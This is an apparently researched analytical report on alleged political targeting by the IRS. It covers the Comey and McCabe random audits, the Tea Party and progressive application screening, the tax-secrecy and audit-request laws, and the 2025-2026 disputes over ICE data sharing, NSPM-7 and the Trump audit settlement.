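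Dean had advised his colleagues to keep their targets few, which would have defeated this kind of test. To find a handful of ordered audits, or favors to a small group of taxpayers, investigators have to read the files and check what prompted each decision. According to Feinsilber, Woodworth was less confident about how the IRS had handled the seven reported friends of the White House, a group too small for a useful audit rate.

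A high audit rate can also mislead when investigators notice people because they were audited. In 1975 a newspaper reported allegations that the IRS had harassed 28 civil rights activists in Mississippi. GAO's *Allegations That IRS Harassed Mississippi Civil Rights Activists Unsupported* (1978) counted 45 audits of these people for the tax years 1970 through 1975, or more than one for every four returns if each person filed one return a year. But a reporter who looks for activists who were audited will find a group with a high audit rate, even if the IRS treats activists like everyone else. GAO examined the files and found that the IRS had selected the returns by its normal procedures, with one possible exception.

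### Two FBI directors in a random sample

The IRS came under suspicion for auditing James Comey and Andrew McCabe even though it selected their returns at random, which should be the easiest method to defend. President Donald Trump fired Comey as FBI director in 2017, and his administration fired McCabe, a former acting director, in 2018. In July 2022 the New York Times revealed that the IRS had audited Comey's return for 2017 and McCabe's for 2019. Both audits were part of the National Research Program, which audits a random sample of returns to measure how well taxpayers comply. Accounting Today's *IRS audited former FBI directors Comey and McCabe* reports that Comey's audit lasted more than a year and cost him and his wife $5,000 in accountant's fees.

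The Times, as quoted in The Washington Times (2022), pointed to the "minuscule chances" of the IRS picking both men. Those chances depended on their tax returns. TIGTA's *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022) explains that the IRS divided returns into 88 groups by features such as income and business activity, and sampled some groups far more heavily than others. The odds of selection ranged from 1 in 58,692 to 1 in 138 for 2017, and from 1 in 65,005 to 1 in 202 for 2019. The chance of drawing both men was therefore about 1 in 28,000 if both were in the most heavily sampled group, and about 1 in 3.8 billion if both were in the least heavily sampled group.

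Those figures exaggerate the coincidence, because nobody had named these two men in advance. Audits of any two of Trump's prominent critics would have caused the same alarm. The IRS also later cut each year's sample from about 10,900 returns to 4,000, so a selected return had to remain in the smaller sample to be audited. If there were 200 such critics, all in the most heavily sampled group, the chance of at least two audits over the two years would be about 23 percent. If they were all in a middle group, with initial odds of roughly 1 in 4,600, it would be about 1 in 2,000. Without the critics' tax details, nobody can say which figure is closer to the true chance.

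TIGTA checked the selection process instead of arguing about the odds. The IRS's software uses a starting number, called a seed, to generate 200 million random numbers between 0 and 1. Each week it sorts the new returns by taxpayer identification number and assigns each one the next random number. It selects a return if its number is no higher than the sampling rate for its group. At a rate of 0.0072, for example, it would select a return assigned 0.0009.

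The same seed always produces the same numbers in the same order, so anyone with the seed, the software and the returns can repeat the draw. A contractor who had not worked on the original selections repeated it for returns processed through April 2018 and July 2020, and got the same results. The contractor also read the code that made the final selections and found no taxpayer's identification number hidden in it. After its own checks, TIGTA concluded that the original samples were random. It did not test about 770 returns, filed on a new form for older taxpayers, that the IRS had selected separately because of a programming defect.

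The IRS later cut the samples to 4,000 returns because it lacked the staff to examine them in full. This step was less secure because officials did not record the new seeds before using them. Someone who wanted to keep a particular return in the sample could have tried different seeds until it stayed in. About 37 percent of the returns survived the cut, so this would have taken about three tries on average. But changing the seed could not have added a person whom the original draw had missed. TIGTA found no misconduct and said it would look further into how officials had chosen the seeds.

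Richard Neal, the Democratic chairman of the House tax committee, told The Hill that the inspector general's review of the Comey and McCabe audits eased only some concerns (*Treasury watchdog finds no Trump retribution evidence in Comey, McCabe audits*). He had also asked the IRS whether it had selected either man for any other audit from 2017 to 2022, which a review of one random program could not show. The headline of Federal Times' *Tax audits of Comey, McCabe were random, inspector general says* (2022) did not mention the remaining concerns.

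### Comparing one side with the other

In July 2012 the IRS tried to sort its queue of potentially political applications by political leaning, using only the applicants' names. According to TIGTA's *Review of Selected Criteria Used to Identify Tax-Exempt Applications for Review* (2017), the agency judged that about three-quarters of the 199 social welfare groups leaned conservative and fewer than ten leaned liberal. Slightly over half of the 84 charities looked conservative, and the rest had no obvious leaning.

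A lopsided queue does not prove biased selection, because more groups on one side may have applied. If 300 conservative groups and 20 liberal ones had applied, all planning to campaign, a neutral screener would have produced a queue that was 94 percent conservative. Investigators need to know what share of each side's applications the IRS set aside.

The inspector general's June 2013 letter to Representative Sander Levin came closest to separating political bias from chance and poor management. The inspector general had found 20 applications, filed between May 2010 and May 2012, from groups with "progress" or "progressive" in their names. The IRS had set aside six of them, or 30 percent, for extra scrutiny. *House Oversight Staff Report Details IRS Investigation Findings* (Issa, 2014) puts the number at seven. For groups with "Tea Party," "Patriots" or "9/12" in their names, the share was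 at most about 89 percent, allowing for the 12 missed applications in the inspector general's July correction.

The gap between 30 and 89 percent is too wide to be luck, but even a neutral screener would have set aside more of the Tea Party groups. "Progress" is an ordinary word that a neighborhood improvement club might use, whereas a group that calls itself a Tea Party is almost certainly interested in politics. Still, in TIGTA's random sample, among groups that all showed signs of significant campaigning, screeners had set aside those with the conservative names far more often than the rest, so the names themselves made a difference, not just the groups' plans.

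In 2017 TIGTA examined whether the IRS had also singled out groups on the left. It found 259 criteria that the agency might have used to select applications between 2004 and 2013. Most concerned problems unrelated to campaigns, such as fraud or links to terrorism. TIGTA studied 17 of them. Congressional staff from both parties had suggested 11, the IRS had suggested one, and five came from training documents that the agency had not given TIGTA during its first audit.

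The inspectors identified 146 political applications that the IRS had processed under these criteria or while they were in use. The table shows five of the criteria.

| Criterion | Groups it covered | Political cases | Cases with unnecessary questions | Cases lasting more than a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive | Groups with the word in their names | 61 | 7 | 8 |
| ACORN successors | Re-formed chapters of a community-organizing network | 14 | 6 | 8 |
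| Emerge | Groups training Democratic women to run for office | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Occupy | Groups linked to protests against economic inequality | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| We the People | Groups using the opening words of the Constitution | 9 | 0 | 7 |

The 146 cases were not all liberal groups, although some news coverage suggested they were. The criteria included "Border Patrol" and "Paying National Debt" as well as "We the People." But the study disproves the claim that the IRS singled out only conservatives. In October 2010, for example, a manager told screeners how to spot ACORN's successors by signs that included mobilizing low-income voters and advocating laws to provide "economic, health care, and housing justice for the poor." That rule selected groups by their policy positions, just as the June 2011 criteria for Tea Party cases did.

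The IRS had some reason to look at ACORN's successors, because members of Congress had made allegations about the original organization and an IRS research team had recommended further investigation. It also had a reason to look at the Emerge applicants, which trained only women affiliated with the Democratic Party. A timeline published with Hatch and Wyden's statement shows that the Cincinnati office sent two Emerge applications to Washington in October 2008, where officials held them until a related court case ended. Managers were still writing sensitive case reports about Emerge groups in January 2010, a month before anyone flagged a Tea Party application. By then, the IRS was already in the habit of collecting similar political cases, asking Washington for help and letting them wait.

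The study can't show that the IRS treated both sides equally. The agency had kept a list of selected cases for only one of the 17 criteria. For the others, TIGTA searched an IRS database for groups with matching names, then checked their files for evidence of why they had been selected. It confirmed that the IRS had processed 83 of the 146 applications because of the criteria. The IRS had the other 63 while the criteria were in use, but their files did not explain why it had looked at them. TIGTA did not judge whether any of the criteria was appropriate.

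The waiting times are also hard to compare. The IRS finished 53 of the 61 "Progressive" cases within a year, while most of the political cases open in December 2012 had already been open longer than that. But the 2017 study covered nine years, and some of the progressive groups may have applied before work stopped in October 2010. TIGTA's *Agency Statement On Audit Report* (2017) warned against comparing the totals with those from 2013, though it noted that the IRS's other criteria had affected significantly fewer groups.

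### Missing records of the cases the IRS dropped

The Joint Committee had faced a similar problem in the 1990s. The press had accused the IRS of auditing conservative nonprofits that opposed President Bill Clinton. In March 1997, for the first time since Watergate, Congress ordered the committee's staff to investigate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress to Probe IRS Audits of Conservative Nonprofits* (1997).

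The Joint Committee on Taxation (2000) identified 142 organizations and related individuals whose cases might be relevant. Its staff read the complete files on 83 of them and interviewed 57 current and former IRS employees. They found "no credible evidence" that the IRS had chosen organizations for audit, or changed how it conducted audits, because of the organizations' views. They also found no credible evidence that the Clinton administration had intervened in the selection.

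The staff could see from the files what had prompted the audits. News stories and letters from outsiders had led to some audits of both Clinton's opponents and his supporters. But until mid-1998, most IRS district offices destroyed such material when they decided not to act on it. If the IRS had received equally good tips about two groups and audited only the conservative one, most offices would have destroyed the tip about the other. The staff acknowledged that they could not test for this pattern.

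Their finding that there was no credible evidence of bias is therefore much stronger for the individual files they read than for the IRS's overall choice of targets. Even the individual findings were hard for outsiders to accept, because the law barred the staff from discussing any organization's case. Joseph Farah, whose nonprofit had complained of a political audit, called the report a "whitewash," according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *IRS Didn't Treat Conservative Groups Unfairly, Report Says*, and the staff could not answer him by publishing their evidence.

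The investigation did uncover one apparent attempt at interference. In 1997 White House officials contacted several IRS employees and tried to get confidential tax information about members of an exempt organization. The employees refused and reported the contact to the Treasury's inspector general. The staff could establish what had happened because someone had recorded the request. They would not have had similar evidence if an IRS employee had decided to ignore a tip and left no record of the decision.

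### Whether a name can be a fair reason

A difference in treatment is politicized only if tax law gives no reason for it. Philip Hackney, a law professor who had worked in the IRS chief counsel's office but not on the Tea Party cases, thinks TIGTA was too quick to condemn the use of names. The IRS cannot examine everyone, so it has to single out some taxpayers to enforce the law. *Should the IRS Never "Target" Taxpayers?* (Hackney, 2015) gives two hypothetical cases where searching by name makes sense.

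In one example, agents discover that four applicants called Acme Charity or Acme Foundation are cheating the parents of disabled children. They would be foolish not to search for other applicants with those names. In the other example, ten groups called New Charity apply at once, all planning an activity that the tax rules don't clearly cover. Nobody suspects them of wrongdoing, but sending all ten to the same specialist helps the IRS treat them consistently. Hackney considers the New Charity example close to what happened in Cincinnati.

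Hackney also argues that the IRS broke no law. To prove illegal selective enforcement, a taxpayer generally has to show that officials deliberately chose targets by an unjustifiable standard, such as race or religion. The IRS had also sent many groups with other names to the same team. But Hackney holds officials to a higher ethical standard when their work affects free speech, and concludes that the IRS did not take enough care.

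Critics usually object that names and opinions are the wrong basis for scrutiny, and the Acme example shows why. Acme's name matters only because agents have already found fraud and suspect that the same people are behind the other applications. Tea Party groups shared beliefs, but one group's plan to campaign was little evidence of what another would do. The Tea Party name also expressed an opinion, so people could avoid the extra scrutiny by keeping their opinions out of their groups' names.

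Hackney's New Charity example is a better defense, but it works only if the specialist also receives applications from groups with other names that plan the same activity, and screeners in Cincinnati missed most of those. The example also assumes that being sent to the specialist doesn't harm the applicant. That might have been a fair assumption in March 2010, but not after work on the cases stopped that October.

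Hackney's argument justifies a more limited use of names. Once officials have found a legal question in one application, they can search by name for others that may raise it, as long as they also search for the activity itself and write down why each case needs review. TIGTA's objection to any use of names would rule out even this. But Hackney's argument doesn't justify what the IRS did, because its employees kept using the names instead of reading about the groups' activities.

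### The search for a motive

Investigators from the two parties disagreed about why the IRS had acted this way. Hatch argued that the Obama administration's political agenda had guided the agency and that Lois Lerner's personal politics had affected its work. Wyden said there was no evidence of political interference and that the IRS had treated both sides equally. The findings they shared were about management. Lerner's division had made seven badly planned attempts to clear the queue, and few managers had worried about the delays.

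The Senate Finance Committee found that for three years the IRS did not audit a single exempt organization accused of improper campaigning. This counts against a deliberate effort to punish conservatives, because an official who wanted to hurt Tea Party groups could have audited those that already had their exemptions. The lack of audits suggests that the agency was avoiding political activity by exempt groups altogether.

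The evidence about Lerner's politics is thin. In an October 2004 email included in the timeline, written more than a year before she took charge of exempt organizations, she told a friend that she hoped to celebrate after the election but that it looked "iffy." This suggests she wanted the Democrats to win. But the IRS was wrong to treat the opinions of the Meiklejohn library's officers as evidence against the library, and the same standard should apply to an IRS official. Her opinions matter only if they affected her decisions. She let the applications languish, but she also ordered staff to stop using the names.

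In a report, the House oversight committee's Republican staff offered a broader theory. Issa blamed pressure from President Barack Obama and other Democrats, who had attacked conservative nonprofits after the *Citizens United* decision. The report opens with Obama's October 14, 2010, remarks about groups with "innocuous-sounding names." Five days later, Lerner told an audience at Duke University that everyone wanted the IRS to "fix the problem," though she added that she couldn't do anything right then.

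Those remarks came seven months after the search for Tea Party names began, so they could not have caused it. The officials involved seem to have been worried about publicity, which is a simpler explanation. On February 25, 2010, a screener in Cincinnati told his manager about the first Tea Party application because the movement had been in the news. He also noted that the group said it might support candidates, which was a proper reason to look more closely. A more senior manager asked her superior to tell Washington about a "potentially politically embarrassing case." Similarly, in 1961 a newspaper clipping was enough for William Loeb to start looking into right-wing groups. Political pressure could still have made officials more cautious about approving applications later, but showing this would require evidence that someone acted because of it.

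The House Oversight Committee's Democrats looked for such a person in the same interviews and found none. None of the 39 witnesses reported any White House involvement or political motive, according to their report, *No Evidence of White House Involvement or Political Motivation in IRS Screening* (2014). The screener who chose the search terms said he had no political affiliation. His manager, who called himself a conservative Republican, said he had gathered the cases so the IRS would treat them consistently. A senior TIGTA investigator had also reviewed more than 5,000 employee emails and concluded that staff had pulled the applications because their instructions were unclear.

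These interviews are good evidence that nobody ordered the screening for political reasons, because an order would have had to pass through several of the witnesses, some of them Republicans. They are weaker evidence about private bias, which people rarely admit and may not recognize in themselves. Some written evidence was also lost when Lerner's hard drive failed in 2011, and the IRS did not tell Congress promptly. Hatch and Wyden said the agency's handling of the records had delayed their investigation by more than a year. By late 2014, TIGTA had recovered about 30,000 of her emails.

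The Justice Department ended its criminal investigation in October 2015 and charged no one. It told Congress that it had found mismanagement and poor judgment but no evidence of political motives that would support a prosecution. Republicans had already questioned the inquiry's independence because one of its leading lawyers had donated to Obama. The decision is weak evidence either way, because prosecutors have to prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt and treating applicants unfairly is not necessarily a crime.

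### What the evidence shows about 2013

Neither senator's explanation fits all the evidence. Wyden was wrong to say that the IRS treated both sides equally, because its screeners caught campaigning groups with Tea Party names and missed most others. Hatch claimed that the administration's agenda guided the agency, but people who wanted to connect the White House to the screening investigated for years and found no witness or document that did.

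The best-supported account is that IRS employees noticed a movement in the news, searched applications for its name because that was easy, and then left the matching ones in a queue that nobody managed properly. This was still politicized scrutiny, even if no official wanted to help either party, because a group's political identity affected whether the IRS set its application aside and how long it waited. Tax law gave no reason to treat such a group differently from one with the same plans and another name.

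Some managers might still have worked harder to clear a backlog of applications from groups they liked. The Emerge cases come closest to testing this. The IRS took more than two years on four of those six applications, all from groups that helped Democrats. That suggests the office could neglect either side, but six cases are too few to settle the question.

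## Laws on tax secrecy and on asking for an audit

Nixon's aides wanted the IRS to show them people's tax files and to audit people they disliked. Congress restricted access to tax files in 1976 by rewriting section 6103 of the tax code, and made requesting such audits a crime in 1998 by adding section 7217. Both laws mainly guard against people outside the IRS who seek files or audits from it, so they had little bearing on the Cincinnati screening, which the agency's own employees started. They matter much more to the disputes of 2025 and 2026, when a president and his cabinet openly took an interest in particular taxpayers.

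### Who could read tax returns before 1976

The old section 6103 defined tax returns as public records but allowed inspection only under rules that the president and the Treasury wrote, so the executive branch controlled its own access. This let the FBI and the CIA get returns without giving a specific purpose, and it let Commissioner Thrower give the White House a summary of the Wallace investigation. Nobody outside the executive branch had to approve such requests or be told about them.

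A president could also open a whole class of returns to inspection. In January 1973 Nixon signed an executive order that let the Department of Agriculture inspect farmers' income tax returns for statistics. Members of Congress objected, and he revoked it the next year. The 1976 law took this power away and let only Congress decide who may see a return.

### What section 6103 forbids

Section 6103 makes returns and return information confidential unless the tax code provides an exception. Return information includes a taxpayer's income, deductions and debts. It also includes whether the IRS has audited the taxpayer, is doing so, or plans to, so an official discloses confidential information just by confirming that an audit exists.

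The exceptions are numerous, and many have nothing to do with politics. These matter most for political misuse:

| Who wants the information | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| IRS and Treasury employees | Official tax duties that call for it |
| The president | A request he has personally signed, with the taxpayer's name and a specific reason |
| Investigators of non-tax crimes, for material the taxpayer supplied | A federal judge's order |
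| Investigators of non-tax crimes, for other material and for addresses | A written request from a senior official, with the taxpayer's name and address and a specific reason |
| Investigators of terrorism | A written request with a specific reason, or a judge's order for material the taxpayer supplied |
| Chairs of Congress's tax committees | A written request |

The president may name White House employees to receive tax information for him. Every quarter, he must report most of his requests, with the reasons, to the Joint Committee on Taxation. The committee keeps these reports secret unless it decides that disclosure is in the national interest. Under these rules, Vernon Acree's favors to John Caulfield would have been crimes. H. R. Haldeman would have needed Nixon's signature to get the Wallace report, and members of Congress would have learned about the request within months.

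Someone who discloses tax information without authorization can get up to five years in prison. Charles Littlejohn, who worked for an IRS contractor, received that sentence in January 2024 for leaking the tax information of Donald Trump and thousands of wealthy people to news organizations. The taxpayer can also sue for at least $1,000 per disclosure, but must do so within two years of discovering it.

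### How secrecy hides misuse

The same law keeps the files of similar taxpayers secret, and an outsider would need those files to prove political bias. It also gives an official who has done something wrong the same legal reason to stay silent as an honest one.

Section 6103 does not stop taxpayers from disclosing their own tax information, so a group that thinks the IRS has singled it out can publish the agency's letters, as some applicants did in 2012. Publishing these letters can expose harassment but not favoritism.

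Since 1998, IRS employees who suspect misconduct have been allowed to show tax files to Congress's tax committees. Showing the same files to a reporter is still a crime. This restriction protects taxpayers' privacy, but it also lets the committee chairs, who belong to the majority party, largely decide whether anyone investigates.

### Taxpayers' addresses and immigration enforcement

A request for immigrants' addresses became the largest test of section 6103 in 2025. The immigrants were not political opponents, but the dispute showed how well the law protects tax data when an administration badly wants it.

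IRS leaders at first refused to give the Department of Homeland Security the addresses of 700,000 people it suspected of being in the country illegally. The Spokesman-Review's *IRS rejected request for addresses of people*, a Washington Post story, describes the memo in which the department asked for them. The department also wanted IRS agents to investigate businesses that might employ such people, "without regard for any threshold, floor, or internal policy" on opening a case. In Trump's first term, the IRS had assured immigrants that the law did not allow it to share their tax data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), an agency within that department.

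In April 2025 the two sides signed an agreement, and the acting IRS commissioner resigned. The agreement relied on the exception for non-tax crimes, under which an agency must already have the taxpayer's name and address before it asks for more. That requirement makes sense when investigators are checking whether a known person has moved, but it fits poorly with a bulk search for people whose whereabouts the government does not know.

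ICE asked for 1.28 million records that June. FedScoop's *IRS official says agency improperly shared some taxpayer data with ICE* reports that the IRS ran the names through a computer script, found 47,289 matches and gave ICE the results in August. A senior IRS official, Dottie Romo, later swore that some of ICE's entries had incomplete addresses or gave only the name of a jail. She put these cases at less than 5 percent of the matches, or fewer than 2,400.

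A federal judge found in February 2026 that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times, or in 90 percent of the matches, according to FedScoop's *Watchdog flags security issues with IRS-ICE data-sharing agreement*. This is far higher than Romo's figure. The judge counted every address the IRS had disclosed after matching taxpayer identification numbers, while Romo counted only those where the address from ICE was plainly inadequate.

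By then, courts had already intervened. In November 2025 a judge barred the IRS from sharing more addresses because it had violated the law on how agencies make decisions, as FedScoop's *Senators demand answers from Treasury on IRS’s data-sharing deal with ICE* explains. Another judge stopped ICE from using the data it already had. In a second lawsuit, the federal appeals court in Washington declined in February 2026 to block the agreement, because the exception for written requests covers addresses. But an appeals court later found that the procedure the agencies had used was "likely contrary to law," according to FedScoop. The court dismissed the complaint that this finding would hamper law enforcement as "a gripe with Congress, not the court."

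The IRS can therefore give ICE an address in a properly documented case, but the courts have objected to how it handled bulk requests. Their orders came after the August transfer and could not undo the disclosure. Homeland Security and ICE promised not to use or copy the data.

### Section 7217 word by word

Section 6103 controls who can see a tax file, but it does not stop a president who has never seen one from asking for an audit. For more than two decades after Nixon, the main barrier to such requests was custom. Steuerle notes that Congress turned the custom into law in 1998 partly because its tax staff feared that improper influence would damage taxpayers' view of the whole tax system.

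Section 7217 of the Internal Revenue Code bars the president, the vice president, the staff of their executive offices, and the holders of cabinet-level posts from asking any IRS employee, "directly or indirectly," to conduct or terminate an audit or other investigation of a particular taxpayer's tax liability. It expressly exempts the attorney general, presumably because the Justice Department prosecutes tax crimes and must be able to request investigations. It also does not cover members of Congress, party officials, the director of the FBI or managers inside the IRS.

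The list of officials rests on the assumption that the Treasury secretary and the head of the IRS are different people, which was no longer true in 2026. Scott Bessent was Treasury secretary and also performed the commissioner's duties. He could not ask for an audit of a named taxpayer as secretary, yet he supervised the employees who open audits. The text has no exception for someone in both roles, so the safest reading is that the ban still applied to him, though it is awkward to call an instruction from an agency's own head a "request."

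The law covers requests to start or stop an investigation, but it is less clear whether it covers requests to speed one up, slow one down or treat someone leniently. When John Ehrlichman pressed the IRS to interview Lawrence O'Brien before the 1972 election, the investigation was already open. A prosecutor could argue that Ehrlichman was asking the agency to "conduct" it, but a defense lawyer could reply that the IRS was doing so anyway.

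The request must also concern a "particular taxpayer." Presidents need to be able to set priorities, such as a campaign against offshore tax evasion, without committing a crime. But an official could try to get around the law by describing a target instead of naming it. For example, an order to examine every university founded in Massachusetts before 1640 would cover only Harvard. A court might well treat that as an indirect request about one taxpayer, but a category of 20 or 200 groups would be harder to judge.

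All three exceptions require a written request. An official may forward a taxpayer's request to the IRS, such as one for help with a stalled case, or ask for tax information under section 6103. The Treasury secretary may make a request that follows from a change in tax policy.

IRS employees who receive a forbidden request must report it to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). Anyone who willfully makes such a request, or who fails to report one, faces a fine of up to $5,000, up to five years in prison, or both. The duty to report gives employees a strong reason to speak up and an excuse to refuse, since they can tell a superior that they have no choice under the law.

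The penalties are weaker in practice than they look. The text gives taxpayers no right to sue, so enforcement depends on the Justice Department, which answers to the president, and he can also pardon his aides. The Supreme Court held in *Trump v. United States* (2024) that a former president has at least presumptive immunity from prosecution for official acts.

### Dean's request under the 1998 law

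If section 7217 had existed in September 1972, it would have covered John Dean's visit to Commissioner Walters to ask for investigations of McGovern's supporters. Dean worked in the White House, and his list named the people to be investigated. A request about several hundred named people is still a request about each of them, so the list's length would not have protected him. The law also covers indirect requests, so Ehrlichman would have been at risk too if, as Dean told Walters, he was behind the request.

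Had the 1998 law been in force then, Walters would have had to report Dean's request to the inspector general, who would have known about it before the election. Walters could have gone to prison for locking the list in his safe without reporting it.

The law would not have stopped the Special Service Staff. IRS officials founded the unit, and it got its names from the FBI and the Justice Department, and section 7217 does not bind officials at either agency. Tom Charles Huston could have written most of his memos without breaking the law, because they pressed for action on left-wing organizations in general.

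### The president's posts about Harvard

On April 15, 2025, a day after Harvard rejected his administration's demands for changes there, Trump wrote on Truth Social that perhaps the university should lose its tax-exempt status. On May 2 he wrote, "We are going to be taking away Harvard's Tax Exempt Status." A White House spokesman said that the IRS would act independently and that any investigations had begun before the first post.

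The law applies to the president, and Harvard is a particular taxpayer. He called for an end to Harvard's exemption rather than for an audit, but the difference is small because the IRS generally has to complete an audit before it can revoke an exemption. It is less clear whether a public post counts as a request to an IRS employee.

If a president's public post counts as a request under the law, every IRS employee who reads it must report it to TIGTA, which seems an absurd result and might lead a court to read the law narrowly. But a president can make his wishes known to the IRS in public. President Kennedy's mild remark at a news conference in 1961 was enough to start a series of audits, and Trump's posts were much more direct. Trump's first post could pass as an opinion, but his second came closer to an instruction because it announced a decision that only the IRS could carry out.

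Nobody has tested the question in court. Talking Points Memo's *FBI Builds Out National NSPM-7 Center to Track Dissent, Docs Show* reports that the IRS is not known to have tried to revoke any charity's exemption for political reasons. Trump's posts are public, but it is unknown whether anyone at the IRS acted on them.

### NSPM-7 and groups without names

On September 10, 2025, a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Fifteen days later Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), on domestic terrorism and organized political violence. It directed the IRS commissioner to ensure that no tax-exempt organization was directly or indirectly financing either. It also directed the IRS to refer such organizations, and their officers and employees, to the Justice Department for possible prosecution, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Directs IRS to Police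 Tax-Exempts on Political Violence* (2025).

The administration says it wants to stop the funding of political violence. Tax law supports that aim, since a charity that pays for violence is not doing charitable work. The Justice Department told CBS News, for its report *FBI and IRS to investigate nonprofit groups for domestic terrorism links*, that it was committed to protecting law enforcement from attack and protecting everyone's freedom to speak without fear of violence.

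Critics object to the warning signs of violence that the memorandum gives officials, which include "anti-capitalism" and "extremism on migration, race, and gender." In December 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi used similar criteria in a memo to law enforcement agencies. She told them to search their files for information on antifa, a loose movement of anti-fascist activists, and to consider tax crimes. She also ordered the FBI to compile a list of groups whose acts might constitute domestic terrorism. Tom Brzozowski, a former Justice Department lawyer who specialized in domestic terrorism, questioned whether the FBI had the factual basis needed to put groups on such a list.

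Section 7217 probably does not cover NSPM-7. The section binds the president, but his order to the IRS described a category and named no taxpayer. The order also concerned the funding of violence, which is only partly a question of tax liability. Bondi could name any taxpayer because the law exempts the attorney general. But if she passed on a name from the White House, the official who supplied it would have made an indirect request.

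An older rule in the IRS manual bars the agency's criminal investigators from opening a case because of political affiliation, as the former IRS fraud counsel writing for Mondaq notes. The rule covers IRS employees, whom section 7217 does not restrain, but it is an internal instruction with no criminal penalty of its own.

In October 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported a plan to put Trump's allies in charge of the criminal unit and reduce the role of IRS lawyers in its cases. beSpacific's *Trump Team Plans IRS Overhaul to Enable Pursuit of Left-Leaning Groups* quotes the newspaper's account, which relied on unnamed sources. Some of them said a senior IRS official had drawn up a list of possible targets that included major Democratic donors. If so, the list resembled Dean's, but its author worked inside the IRS, so section 7217 would apply only if the White House or a cabinet member had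 asked for the list.

### What the IRS criminal unit has done

The IRS has confirmed that its criminal investigators work with the FBI on these cases. Frank Bisignano, the agency's chief executive, told senators in April 2026 that 15 employees were on the task force, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Moves Workers to DOJ for Domestic Terrorism Task Force* (2026). The watchdog group American Oversight obtained records that list 13 employees, of whom ten are agents and three analysts.

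In November 2026 The New York Times reported on an internal memo about the work of IRS staff from March to July. According to Talking Points Memo's *A Peek at What We Still Don’t Know*, the newspaper saw only the first six of the memo's eight pages, and the last two apparently identified the groups under investigation. IRS staff had begun at least four criminal investigations, referred at least four tax-exempt groups to the agency's civil side for audits, and worked with nine grand juries. They had also helped the FBI look for problems in nonprofits' annual returns. Most of those returns are public, so that search did not in itself require an exception to section 6103.

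Some of the work followed acts of violence that any government would investigate, and tracing money in such cases starts with someone's conduct. The task force helped after a shooting at the White House Correspondents' Association dinner in April and another at a San Diego mosque in May.

The work on protests at Delaney Hall, an immigration detention center in Newark, New Jersey, is harder to judge. IRS staff examined subpoenaed payment records of people arrested there and of businesses they believed might be funding the protests. They also used facial recognition and tattoo databases to identify people. An arrest is at least a response to alleged conduct. But paying for a protest is legal, so investigators needed some reason to think that a business had paid for violence or broken the tax laws, and the published parts of the memo contain no such reason.

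FIRE adds that the task force is investigating "doxxing" (publishing personal details about officials), a term the administration has applied to photographing immigration agents. The four groups' identities and the evidence that first drew attention to them are not public.

Officials also discussed a faster audit that would end the exemption of any group whose leaders had been indicted. A grand jury can indict someone after hearing only the prosecutor's side, so the proposal could have punished a group before anyone had proved a crime. According to Freedom Bunker's *Internal Memo Reveals What Trump’s IRS Has Been Doing To Left-Wing Groups* (2026), a summary of the Times story, IRS lawyers doubted the proposal's legal basis and the agency has not adopted it. The October 2025 plan would reportedly have reduced the influence of lawyers like these.

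The memo shows that IRS investigators took part in this work and roughly how many cases they opened, but not that they chose anyone for holding left-wing views. The published part also does not show that a White House employee or cabinet member asked for a case against a particular group, which a violation of section 7217 would require.

### The Treasury's reported plan for named nonprofits

A plan reported in August 2026 came closer to what section 7217 forbids. On August 27 the New York Post wrote that Bessent and the IRS could revoke the tax exemptions of left-wing nonprofits, naming George Soros's Open Society Foundations, the Southern Poverty Law Center and the Council on American-Islamic Relations. According to Common Dreams, three unnamed sources said that Bessent's inner circle was drafting the plan, which could also lead to large bills for back taxes and penalties.

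House Democrats Doggett and Sewell (2026) wrote to Bisignano on September 1 that the story described the misconduct they had asked him about in April. At that time, the IRS had said only that it had assigned their letter for a response. After the September letter, Senators Ron Wyden and Raphael Warnock opened their own inquiry and demanded the plan, the criteria for choosing groups, and the names of any organizations that executive branch officials had recommended for investigation.

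If the story is accurate, the names matter legally because they identify particular taxpayers. As a cabinet member, Bessent would break the law by asking an IRS employee to audit any of the three groups, unless he did so in writing because of a change in tax policy. A new rule for all charities might count as such a change, but a decision to review three critics of the administration would not.

However, drafting a plan is not making a request, and Bessent's staff might have been discussing groups that the IRS had already chosen itself. The sources were anonymous, and the plan has not become public. The senators asked the right questions, because whether section 7217 applies depends on who first proposed a name and to whom.

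### The order to stop auditing the president

The dispute with the most evidence concerns Trump's own taxes. On January 29, 2026, Trump, two of his sons and the Trump Organization sued the IRS and the Treasury for $10 billion over Littlejohn's leak. The judge, Kathleen Williams, questioned whether a court could hear a case in which the president controlled the agencies he was suing. Both sides had until late May to answer. Trump dropped the suit on May 18, and the Justice Department announced a settlement the same day.

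CBS News' *Trump settles $10 billion lawsuit against IRS over tax returns* reports that the plaintiffs would get an apology but no money, and that the government would create a $1.776 billion fund for other people who said it had been "weaponized" against them. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general and Trump's former criminal defense lawyer, said the aim was to right past wrongs and make sure they never happened again.

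The next day Blanche signed another order. According to PolitiFact, it says the IRS is "forever barred and precluded" from auditing returns that Trump and related people, trusts and businesses filed before May 18. Larson reported in *Trump's settlement in IRS lawsuit includes dropping tax cases, audits* that the order covered both "known and unknown" inquiries. The IRS could still audit Trump's later returns.

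Blanche appears to be the only cabinet-level official who could sign such an order without violating section 7217 himself. But the advocacy group Public Citizen had argued a few days earlier, in its *Letter re 26 U.S.C. § 7217* (2026), that this would not make the deal legal, because the law forbids the president to make even an indirect request. If his lawyers got his audits ended through a settlement, Public Citizen argued, he had made the request through them and the attorney general. IRS employees who received the instruction would have to report it or risk prison.

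That argument depends on showing that Trump's side asked for the release. Trump told reporters that he "didn't do this deal," and only Blanche signed the order on audits. But Trump was the lead plaintiff, his lawyer signed the main agreement, and the release benefited him and his family, so it is hard to believe that the government offered it without being asked.

Williams ruled on July 13 that the two sides had never been real opponents and that Trump had brought the suit in bad faith, to make a private deal look like a court settlement (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, *Order*, 2026). She wrote that the ban on audits "directly contravenes" section 7217, because the law forbids Trump and his lawyers to seek to end an audit of him. She referred one of his lawyers to the Florida Bar for possible discipline and barred another from applying to appear in her district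 for a year. She also prohibited both sides from citing the deal in official proceedings as a settlement of the case.

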